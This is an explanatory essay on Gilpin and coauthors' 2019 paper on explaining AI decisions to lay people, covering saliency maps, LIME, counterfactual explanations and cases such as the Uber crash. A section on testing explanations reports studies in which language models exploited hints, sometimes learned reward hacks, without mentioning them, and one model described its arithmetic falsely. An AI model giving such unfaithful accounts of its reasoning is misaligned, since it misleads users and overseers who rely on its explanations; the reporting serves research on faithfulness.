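# "Explaining Explanations to Society": Leilani Gilpin and Coauthors on Explaining AI Decisions to Non-Experts

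## The paper and the explanation methods it judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people reasons for an AI system's behavior or insight into it. Much of it concerns deep neural networks, which have many layers of learned numerical weights. Nobody can tell how such a network works just by reading its weights, yet engineers use these networks in self-driving cars and other systems where a wrong output can hurt someone.

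*Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019) is a short paper about whom AI explanation methods serve. Leilani Gilpin, Cecilia Testart, Nathaniel Fruchter and Julius Adebayo wrote it while working at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Gilpin was then a doctoral candidate working on autonomous vehicles that can explain their actions, and is now an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The paper was written for a workshop on ethical, social and governance issues in AI, held in Montreal on 7 December 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The four posted it online in January 2019.

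"Explaining Explanations to Society" argues that the explanation methods of its day served people who build neural networks, who want to know whether a model is reliable and where its bugs are. Someone whose loan application was rejected, or an official investigating a crash, wants to know why a particular output occurred and how it could have been different. Gilpin and her coauthors call explanations for developers *inside* explanations and those for everyone else *outside* explanations, and they argue that existing methods could not supply the outside kind. An outside explanation would have to make sense to a person without technical training, be true to the model, and explain why the output occurred. They add that even this would not earn people's trust unless they could also change decisions they disagree with.

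The workshop's call for papers, NIPS's *WESGAI-18* (2018), limited submissions to four pages plus references and treated accepted papers as non-archival, so authors could still publish them elsewhere. The paper is entirely argument; its four authors ran no experiment, tested no users and interviewed no officials. They base their claim that society demands a certain kind of explanation on a handful of cases and on laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis about what people want, but it has to be tested against other people's evidence.

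### Why a neural network is hard to explain

The paper takes most of its concepts from a longer survey, *Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Gilpin, David Bau and four other MIT researchers.

A very small model needs no special explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model with two inputs and two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ is the applicant's debt, the weights themselves are the explanation, because w₁ is how much the score changes for each extra unit of income, whoever the applicant is.

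Nothing like this works for ResNet, a popular image classifier that the survey uses as its example. ResNet has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a single image. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 300 years for one image. The parameters are set by a training procedure that reinforces whatever the middle layers did after a right answer and discourages it after a wrong one, as Gilpin (2020) puts it in slides for a talk also called *Explaining Explanations*. No programmer chooses the parameters or writes down a rule that could later serve as the reason for a decision.

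### Interpretable and complete

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it is interpretable and how complete it is. An explanation is *interpretable* if it describes the inside of a system in a way that people can understand, so it has to be simple enough for its audience and use vocabulary they know. It is *complete* if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets a person anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A printout of every parameter and operation in ResNet would be perfectly complete, since anyone could in principle calculate any output from it, but it would be useless to a reader.

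The workshop paper keeps both terms but defines "complete" more strictly, as true to the model. Gilpin and her coauthors reject a simple linear model fitted to a network's inputs and outputs because it misrepresents what happens inside the network. By the survey's definition, the same linear model would be partly complete, to the extent that its predictions match the network's. Later researchers mostly say *faithful* instead, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with *plausible*, which describes an explanation that people merely find satisfying.

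According to the survey, there is a trade-off between the two qualities, because the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often predict little. The survey doesn't prove this, and in 2020 Gilpin still listed the existence of a provable trade-off as an open question. There are now proofs of a sort, including one in Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its behaviour. If a simpler explanation, meaning one with a shorter program, agreed with the model on every input, that program would also reproduce the model, so the original program could not have been the shortest. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some input. Put this way, the result is close to a tautology, but it settles the question for explanations of a whole model.

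Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the difficulty of the task. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task.

The error here is the average logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts. Task complexity is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. A model that predicts well on a complex task therefore cannot have a short explanation that is faithful in every respect. Shortness stands in for readability in this proof because people can read and remember only so much.

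Both results concern explanations of everything a model does. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to understand one decision, and Rao also shows that an explanation covering only a limited region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there. The trade-off may therefore be much milder for that applicant than the survey's wording suggests.

In their survey, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues worried about researchers who give up accuracy to please the reader. They drew on Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which separates descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. People who rate explanations tend to favour simple ones, so a researcher who optimises for ratings may end up with a system that persuades without informing. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust with a simplified description whose limits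 the user cannot understand, and worse if someone has tuned the description to hide undesirable features. They propose that users should be able to get more detail, even if it is harder to read, and that researchers should judge a method across the whole range from simple to detailed. The warning also applies to the workshop paper, in which Gilpin and her coauthors want explanations to build trust. A false explanation can build trust too, and only their insistence on completeness rules it out.

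### Explaining how an input leads to an output

The survey sorts methods by what they explain. Its largest group deals with *processing*, or why a particular input leads to a particular output.

One answer is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that most affected a network's output. The most direct way to make one is to cover a small patch of a photograph, run the network again, and note how far the score for, say, "dog" falls. Repeating this across the photograph shows which patches matter most. A faster way uses the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a tiny change in each pixel. (For the two-weight model above, the gradient is just w₁ and w₂.)

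Such pictures can mislead. Two months before the workshop, Adebayo and colleagues published a test in which they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. A map that depends on what the network has learned ought to change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM kept producing the same picture even after every weight was random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar images.

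Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of tasks confounded this test, so the tasks rather than the methods may have caused some of the apparent failures. But they do not defend judging a map by eye, and they consider evaluating saliency maps an unsolved problem. The workshop paper does not cite Adebayo's test. It cites two saliency methods, one of which, Grad-CAM, passed the test.

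The other way to explain processing is to fit a simpler stand-in for the network. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this for one prediction at a time. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME makes thousands of copies of a message with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and letting only a few words count. Formally, it looks for the stand-in g that minimises

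L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the message x, and Ω is the complexity of g. The first term penalises unfaithfulness and the second penalises explanations that are too complicated to read.

The classifier got 94% of held-out messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier was only 57% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's word lists to crowd workers who were not machine learning experts, and most could tell this classifier from a better one. This is some evidence that a developer's tool can inform lay people, although choosing between two models is a developer's task.

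LIME's fit is an average over the whole neighbourhood, a weakness that matters more to someone reading a single explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares methods by their error on the narrower set of cases that an explanation picks out. By that measure, LIME did worse than a rival method on 15 of 16 datasets and tied on the other, even though its average fit was better.

### Explaining what a network has encoded

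Methods that explain *representation* describe what information a network holds at a given point inside it, as a programmer might inspect a program's data structures. This is easier than following every operation, because ResNet's billions of operations fall into about 100 layers. Researchers can study a whole layer by reusing its output for a new problem. If a layer from a network trained on everyday objects also helps to tell bird species apart, it must carry information useful for both tasks. Researchers can also study single neurons or filters, called units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes one unit that detects table lamps in a network trained to recognise places, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to recognise objects.

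A concept may also correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many units. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) describe how to find the direction for "striped". An analyst gathers photos of striped things and a set of random photos, runs both through the network, and records the activations (the numbers that one layer produces). A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The network's direction for "striped" is perpendicular to the boundary between them.

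Finding a concept inside a network does not establish that the network's decisions depend on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the related practice of training a classifier on a network's internal activations. The classifier can detect a feature perfectly even when the network ignores that feature. In a partial check described in the survey, researchers train several versions of a network on images with a caption printed across them, and vary how reliably the caption names the right class. They know from separate tests which versions rely on the caption, so they can see whether the "caption" direction is active only in those versions. This check isn't available for the network that scored a real applicant, because nobody has a similar set of controlled versions of it.

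### Systems that produce their own explanations

The remaining methods change the network itself to produce an explanation along with its output. Some use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to parts of the input. These weights show which information passed through. Others train a network to keep separate factors of variation in separate internal dimensions. The most readable results come from networks that also generate a sentence. For example, a system that answers questions about photographs can add a "because" clause in ordinary English. It learns the style from a large set of explanations that people wrote.

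Gilpin, Bau and colleagues point out that one such system generates its sentence after the network has decided, with the decision as an input. A sensible sentence can therefore accompany a decision that the network reached by unreasonable rules, and ratings of how reasonable the sentence sounds will not reveal this. An odd sentence is also hard to diagnose, because the fault may lie in the decision or only in the part of the system that writes the sentence. Language models have made the problem more pressing, because they produce fluent reasons for almost anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

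Adebayo has since taken a different approach, which is to build the explanation into the model's calculation. He is the last author of the 2026 paper by Madsen and colleagues, which came from Guide Labs, a company that MIT News says he co-founded. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has roughly 160 times as many parameters as ResNet. Just before its output stage, it has a layer of human-readable concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. The company reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in that comparison, but it suggests that a readable structure need not reduce performance much.

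The guarantee covers particular questions about an output and leaves most of the network unexplained. It also depends on accurate labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that has also absorbed information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution to an output would be correct, but a person reading the label would not know that gender had played a part.

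## Explanations for developers and explanations for the public

Gilpin and her coauthors define *inside* explanations as those that existed in 2018 and catered to AI developers and experts. These explanations give a plausible technical account of a network, such as which pixels mattered or what one neuron detects. An *outside* explanation has to be interpretable, complete and able to answer a "why" question.

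The paper defines inside explanations by audience and date but outside explanations by quality, so an explanation can be neither, such as a misleading chart made for a bank's customers. If "inside" means "the kind that currently exists", it is close to true by definition that existing methods give only inside explanations. The substantive claim is that none of them meets all the requirements for an outside one. In slides for a later talk, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Gilpin roughly rates visual cues and attention as interpretable but not complete, and descriptions of individual units as complete but not interpretable. Calling the unit descriptions complete seems generous, since the role of one unit accounts for very little of what a network does.

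### What each class of method can answer

The paper has one table, in which Gilpin and her coauthors take the survey's classes of method and list the questions that each can and cannot answer. In paraphrase:

| Class of method | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Processing (such as saliency maps) | Why this input leads to this output | Why these inputs mattered most; how to change the output |
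| Representation (layers, units, directions) | What information the network contains | Why a representation matters for the outputs; how the network learned it |
| Explanation-producing (such as attention or generated sentences) | How the network can explain its behaviour, given an output | What information contributed to the output; how the network could give a different one |

The paper's entry on processing understates what these explanations show about changing the output. Covering patches of a photograph shows how changes to the input affect the output, and LIME's weights predict how a score will move if a word disappears. Decision trees, which the paper puts in the same class, go further because anyone who can follow one can look for a branch that ends in a different decision. In their survey, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues describe DeepRED, which converts a deep network into a tree of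 simple tests. These trees stay close to the original network, but they can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build. It would be fairer to criticize these methods for rarely telling a person, in a usable form, which change would be enough to reverse a decision.

The table's entry for representation methods is right about Network Dissection, which only matches units to concepts, but wrong about the method of Kim and colleagues, which the paper also cites. Once they have found a network's direction for "striped", they measure how a small shift in that direction changes the score for "zebra", which tests whether the output depends on the concept. The entry is more accurate about how the network came to learn the concept, which is a question about its training.

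The entry for explanation-producing systems is odd because someone refused a loan would not ask how a network "can explain its behavior". Gilpin and her coauthors nevertheless think these systems come closest to answering why an output happened, but they object that the explanation may not accurately describe what the model did.

### Two meanings of "why"

Gilpin and her coauthors propose two questions for any decision-making algorithm: "Why did this output happen?" and "How could this output have changed?" They write that existing methods cannot explain why, and that this is their biggest shortcoming for policy purposes. Taken literally, this contradicts the table, where they say that processing methods answer why a particular input leads to a particular output.

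The table's wording comes from the survey, where Gilpin, Bau and colleagues also separate "why" questions from "why-should" questions. If a lender's model lowers an applicant's score because of her postcode, telling her this answers the causal question but leaves open whether a lender should use postcodes at all. The table and the text don't contradict each other if the table is about causes and the text is about justifications.

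But on this reading, no explanation method could meet the paper's demand. Whether postcodes are a fair basis for lending depends on the law, the lender's purpose and how closely postcodes correlate with race, none of which is inside the network. A faithful explanation of an indefensible decision should leave it looking indefensible. The reading also fits the paper poorly, because "How could this output have changed?" is a causal question, and so are most of the questions its authors ask about their cases.

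Another passage in the survey suggests a better reading, that existing methods do answer a causal "why" but stop too early for the public. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues write that a "why" question is answered when the questioner can no longer keep asking why. Someone shown a saliency map can immediately ask why those pixels mattered, which the table lists as a question that can't be answered. This reading is plausible, but it is much weaker than the claim that existing methods cannot explain why. It also gives no rule for when an explanation has gone deep enough, since finding a faulty component may satisfy an engineer but not the family of someone who died.

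### Whether an outside explanation is possible

Gilpin and her coauthors call an explanation complete if it is true to the model's internal concepts, representations and decisions. If it must be true to all of them, the proofs by Rao and by Suzuki and Wang rule out a complete outside explanation of any complex and accurate network, because a faithful account of everything the network does would be too long for anyone to read.

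An outside explanation becomes possible if it only has to be true about the question someone asked. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues leave room for this in their survey by suggesting that completeness be judged on critical characteristics of a model, such as a particular bias. For example, a lender could tell an applicant, "Changing your recorded sex would not have altered this decision." A lay person can understand this statement, and the lender can check it by running the model twice. It can still mislead, because the applicant's first name may also indicate their sex. The lender would need to explain that limit too. Otherwise, it would be winning trust with a simplification, which Gilpin, Bau and colleagues condemn.

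### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Gilpin and her coauthors, relying on press reports from that spring, write that it took several weeks to find the root cause in the car's software, which they describe as a "false positive" in the monitoring of the pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a quite different account in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which it adopted twenty months after the crash and almost a year after the workshop.

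The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 45 mph and was still roughly 110 metres away. This was not a false positive, because she was really there. The system tracked her until the end but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), it changed its classification of her several times. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking could not handle the situation. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the human operator instead. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

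The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too few safeguards against operator complacency as contributing factors, and blamed them on Uber's safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In its findings, the NTSB treated the misclassification as a known kind of limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed.

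Gilpin and her coauthors suggest that a different sensitivity setting on the error monitor, daylight, or a slower pedestrian would have prevented the crash. The system detected Herzberg in good time, so detection was not the main weakness. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) adds that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own assessment, its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

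An engineer with a perfect explanation of the classifier would know why it kept relabelling Herzberg, but not why the car had no working backup or why nobody had noticed that operators stopped watching the road. Those answers lie in design documents and staffing decisions. Gilpin and her coauthors distinguish a failure in one component from an inconsistency between parts that work together, and they consider the inconsistency much harder to diagnose and explain. The Tempe crash was largely a failure of the second kind, because the software left emergencies to an operator who was relying on it to drive.

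They also concede that a system can supply an outside explanation without settling who is responsible. The NTSB, for example, explains why accidents happen, but by regulation it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The paper's source for this case is a Reuters story by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers stopped the programs from penalising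 such terms but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways.

Gilpin and her coauthors describe the mechanism correctly, but they oversimplify when they write that Amazon dropped the tool because its results were extremely biased. The tool also worked poorly. According to a summary printed with the story in Arab News (2018), Amazon shut the project down when the technology was "returning results almost at random".

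They add that there was no way to ensure that a modified version was unbiased. They are right that no one could guarantee this, but bias is easier to measure than to rule out. A company can replace "women's" with "men's" in a stack of CVs and compare the star ratings, without any explanation of how the model works.

The case also supports new explanation methods less than it seems to. Amazon's specialists knew about the bias by 2015, but the public learned of it in October 2018, because five people familiar with the project talked to Reuters. Applicants did not know about the bias because Amazon did not disclose it, and a better way of explaining models would not have changed that.

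### The breast-cancer classifier

Gilpin and her coauthors use a medical example to show that an accurate model may be right for the wrong reasons. They write that one classifier learned the scanner's resolution and so identified cancer from the high-resolution images, and they cite *Leakage in Data Mining* (2012), by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues. Leakage is information about the right answer that gets into a dataset and that a model should not have. The anecdote almost certainly goes back to the KDD Cup of 2008, a contest in which Siemens asked entrants to detect breast cancer from mammography data. Saharon Rosset and Claudia Perlich, who both co-wrote the 2012 paper, were on the winning team, but that team reported something rather different.

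In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) found that a patient's ID number predicted cancer. Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, but in none of the thousand or so with numbers above 4,870,000. The team guessed that the organisers had merged records from different institutions, perhaps a treatment centre and a screening clinic, each with its own range of numbers. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

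The team suspected that deleting the ID numbers would not solve the problem, because images from different sources might differ slightly, for example in their average shade of grey. To test this, they trained a simple statistical model to predict a patient's ID group from the 117 measurements Siemens supplied for each suspicious spot. They used only spots that had turned out to be harmless, so that the model could not infer the group from the presence of cancer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.865 for one group and 0.75 for another. Perlich and colleagues concluded that any reasonable model could infer the patient group to some extent, and with it the likelihood of cancer.

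Perlich told a stronger version of the story in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, in which each machine had its own grey-scale calibration and the model had simply learned where the patient was. "Resolution" is probably a garbled reference to this calibration. Gilpin's slides credit a 2018 talk by Perlich on the same theme, so the paper's anecdote may have come from a spoken account.

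The winning model was a linear model, not a neural network. It had one weight per measurement, much like the income-and-debt example but with more measurements, and the team had found that such models worked better than the alternatives they tried. Anyone could have read the weights, but they would have been little help because Siemens never told the entrants what the 117 measurements meant.

This undercuts the lesson Gilpin and her coauthors draw, that finding such a flaw takes either a keen intuition for the model's inner workings or a model that can answer questions. Perlich and colleagues found it by plotting the data. In a longer account, *Medical Data Mining* (2009), Rosset, Perlich and colleagues recommend that kind of open-minded inspection, together with suspicion of results that look too good and early trials in realistic conditions. Testing on held-out data does not help when the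 held-out data contain the same leak, as they did here. The paper's warning about accurate models is sound, but in this case knowing where the data came from solved the problem.

### Testing whether explanations are true

In their survey, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues suggest checking a saliency map against the slower method of covering each part of the image in turn. This check does not depend on whether the map looks sensible.

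In their 2018 test, Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps changed little when every trained weight was replaced with a random number. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. Its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network, because a handwritten digit's appearance no longer predicts its label, but some methods still traced the digit's outline. A method that fails such a test cannot be showing what the network learned, though passing does not rule out other errors.

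Researchers have also tested the explanations that language models now write for a very large public. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so more detail did not indicate a more honest explanation.

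The same researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a wrong hint. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. The exact rates may be out of date, since newer models have replaced the ones tested. The omissions are still a serious problem for outside explanations, because a reader who sees only the written reasoning cannot tell what is missing.

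A model can also give a wrong explanation of how it reached a correct answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. That explanation is easy to follow and would satisfy almost anyone, but it took a highly technical explanation of the model's internals to show that it was false.

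## What a person affected by a decision needs to know

Gilpin and her coauthors use the example of a rejected loan applicant to show what society wants from an explanation. The applicant wants to know which attribute held the application back and what would have to change for the lender to approve it. Perhaps $1,000 more a month would have been enough, and the applicant might manage that in future. Other possible factors, such as gender, ethnicity or the time of the application, are beyond the applicant's control.

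An invented rule makes the example concrete. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of dollars − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 7. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and has missed one payment scores 8 − 3 = 5. With $1,000 more a month the score would be 7, and with no missed payment it would be 8, so either change would mean approval. The applicant can still look for better-paid work but cannot go back and pay last year's bill on time. Even in a rule this simple, no single attribute held the application back, because fixing either one would have been enough.

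### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give such explanations to anyone who asks about an automated decision. A lender might tell an applicant that their income of £30,000 was too low and that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

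To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x but gets the desired score y′. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the lender's model and d measures how far apart the two applicants are. A large λ forces the altered score close to the target, while d keeps the change small. Wachter and colleagues borrow a phrase from philosophy and call the result the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently.

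What counts as close depends on the choice of d. They suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical person in the data is from the median on feature k. This makes changes cheap in features that vary a lot between people, and it tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

In the invented example, suppose the MAD is $1,000 for income and 2 for missed payments. The raise is then at distance 1 and the clean record at distance 0.5, so a search over whole numbers would recommend the clean record, which the applicant can no longer achieve. If other applicants' incomes varied more, giving a MAD of $4,000, the raise would be at distance 0.25 and the search would recommend it instead, even though nothing about this applicant had changed.

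Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With a plain distance measure, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. Their preferred measure gave readable answers, but for one Black student the answer was a higher exam score and being white.

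Nobody can follow that advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and a statement that fails at one of these can still help with another. "You would have been approved without the missed payment" is no help to an applicant who really missed it, but it tells someone whose bank recorded the payment wrongly what to dispute. Software that removes every unchangeable feature from its suggestions would give more practical advice but hide evidence of discrimination. A lender would therefore need to tell applicants separately what they can do now and what counted against them.

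Counterfactuals also avoid a weakness of simplified approximations such as LIME, which may be accurate only near the case being explained. Wachter and colleagues compare these approximations to pointing a driver north, which is fine for a short trip but unhelpful if the road doubles back. A counterfactual gives specific changes to an applicant's details, and the lender can run the real model with those changes to confirm that the decision is different. It is therefore accurate on the one question it answers, however complicated the model is.

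The proposal appeared a year before the Montreal workshop, but Gilpin and her coauthors do not cite it. They do cite a method by Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh for finding minimal corrections to a network's input. They correctly say that such work is not enough to understand the model's decision-making completely, but their loan applicant does not ask for a complete understanding.

### Where the advice can fail

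A counterfactual describes a change in an applicant's data, which the applicant then has to make in real life. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan consider a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. An applicant who is told to earn more may move to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job to zero, and so may still be refused. Waiting for a raise would improve both features, so a smaller raise than the one suggested might be enough. They also describe someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying employed for another six months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant would do better to wait.

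Applicants also read more into the advice than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank suggests increasing this to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that $15,000 would work as well as $14,000 and that turning 34 will not matter. Both assumptions hold for a simple model, but a complicated one can approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000. The bank's original statement would still be correct, but she would have no way of knowing that a small change in her circumstances might lead to a refusal.

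There are usually many true counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose among them. Barocas and colleagues object that this gives the decision-maker a great deal of power. A bank could favour whichever suggestion brings it more business. Even a well-meaning bank would have to pry further into an applicant's life to work out which change would be easiest for them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a two-day study in which 41 people chose between suggestions in realistic credit scenarios. It proposes that people consider both whether a suggestion is acceptable to them at all and how large a change it requires, weighted by what matters to them. A distance calculated from other people's data cannot measure either of these.

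Listing every option would reduce the lender's power but expose its model. In the invented rule, an applicant who learned that the cut-off is $5,000 a month with one missed payment and $3,500 with none could draw a straight line through those two points and recover the whole rule. Recovering a real model would take many more answers, but Barocas and colleagues think firms worried about their trade secrets are unlikely to offer them.

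Most seriously, a counterfactual does not show whether the rule is justified. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) suggest in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the subject of a decision may ask "Am I being treated fairly?" as well as what to do differently next time. Under the invented rule, one missed payment cancels out $1,500 of monthly income. An applicant told only that $1,000 more would have been enough never learns this, and so cannot ask whether the penalty is reasonable. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

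### From advice to recourse

Gilpin and her coauthors end their paper by demanding recourse, meaning the ability to change or challenge a decision. They want someone who disagrees with an output to be "empowered and able to change the system". Counterfactual advice is close to the opposite, because the applicant has to change to suit the system.

Taken literally, their demand is unworkable, because a lender cannot let every disappointed applicant rewrite its model. A more practical version would let applicants correct errors in their data, have someone reconsider the decision, and sometimes get a bad rule changed for everyone. A counterfactual helps most with correcting data, because it shows the applicant which entry to check. It can also prompt a complaint about a rule, but someone at the lender must have the authority to act on the complaint.

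Even people who accept the rule gain little from advice if the lender replaces its model while they are following it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. Applicants could then rely on those conditions, which would otherwise only describe the current model. The EU's highest court has since mentioned telling people how different data would have changed the result, but this explains a decision without guaranteeing the outcome of a later one.

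Some people are also better placed to use advice than others. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, describe a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. They agree with Gilpin and her coauthors that explanation methods mostly serve developers. Participants who discussed a tool that screens applications to rent flats expected brokers and experienced applicants to use its explanations to improve their next attempt, while disadvantaged applicants kept being rejected. This was informed opinion, and the listed roles included no tenants or borrowers.

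### The 2022 revision

In a later paper, *"Explanation" Is Not a Technical Term* (2022), Gilpin and four coauthors from Northwestern University replace the division between insiders and outsiders with a finer one. They argue that a good explanation depends on its purpose, what its audience already knows, and what information the system can provide about its own reasoning.

Gilpin and her coauthors imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger needs to know that the car was trying to save a life, and a court wants to determine who is responsible for the damage. The 2018 paper had grouped the passenger and the court together as outsiders, although an explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

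Gilpin, Paley and colleagues set out what they consider ideal for four audiences. In simplified form:

| Audience | Main purpose | What the explanation should support | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Debugging | Finding faults in data and features | High |
| Users, such as doctors | Interaction | Exploring what-if questions and comparing cases | Medium |
| Affected people, such as patients | Confidence | Judging risks and deciding what to do | Low |
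| Regulators | Responsibility | Reviewing performance and tracing decisions | High |

The "low" is surprising because Gilpin and her coauthors equate faithfulness with completeness, which the 2018 paper had required of every outside explanation. They do not explain the change, but one of their definitions may justify it. They describe faithfulness as how well an explanation covers the *space* of decisions a system makes, and a patient or borrower may need only one of those decisions explained.

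That defence works only if the explanation is true of the one decision. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues give the example of a method that is "85% faithful", meaning that it fails to explain the model faithfully 15% of the time. A developer who examines hundreds of cases can tolerate that error rate. An applicant whose case falls in the 15% may spend a year earning an extra $1,000 a month when the model required $2,000. For affected people, the table should have specified narrow coverage and high faithfulness within it. As written, it conflicts with the 2018 paper, whose position is better.

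The list of purposes is also a step backwards from the 2018 paper, which ended by demanding recourse for affected people. The list omits contesting a decision from their needs, which it gives as confidence, context and decision support. It assigns what-if questions to the professionals who use the system.

### Trusted without being trustworthy

The most useful addition in the 2022 paper is its distinction between *trusted* and *trustworthy* systems. Whether a system is trusted depends on people's attitudes, but it is trustworthy only if it deserves their reliance. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues warn that explanations can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They call this a new "dark pattern", a term for designs that trick users into acting against their own goals. Rising trust is therefore no evidence that an explanation is good, and "confidence" looks like a poor goal for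 explanations given to the people with the most to lose.

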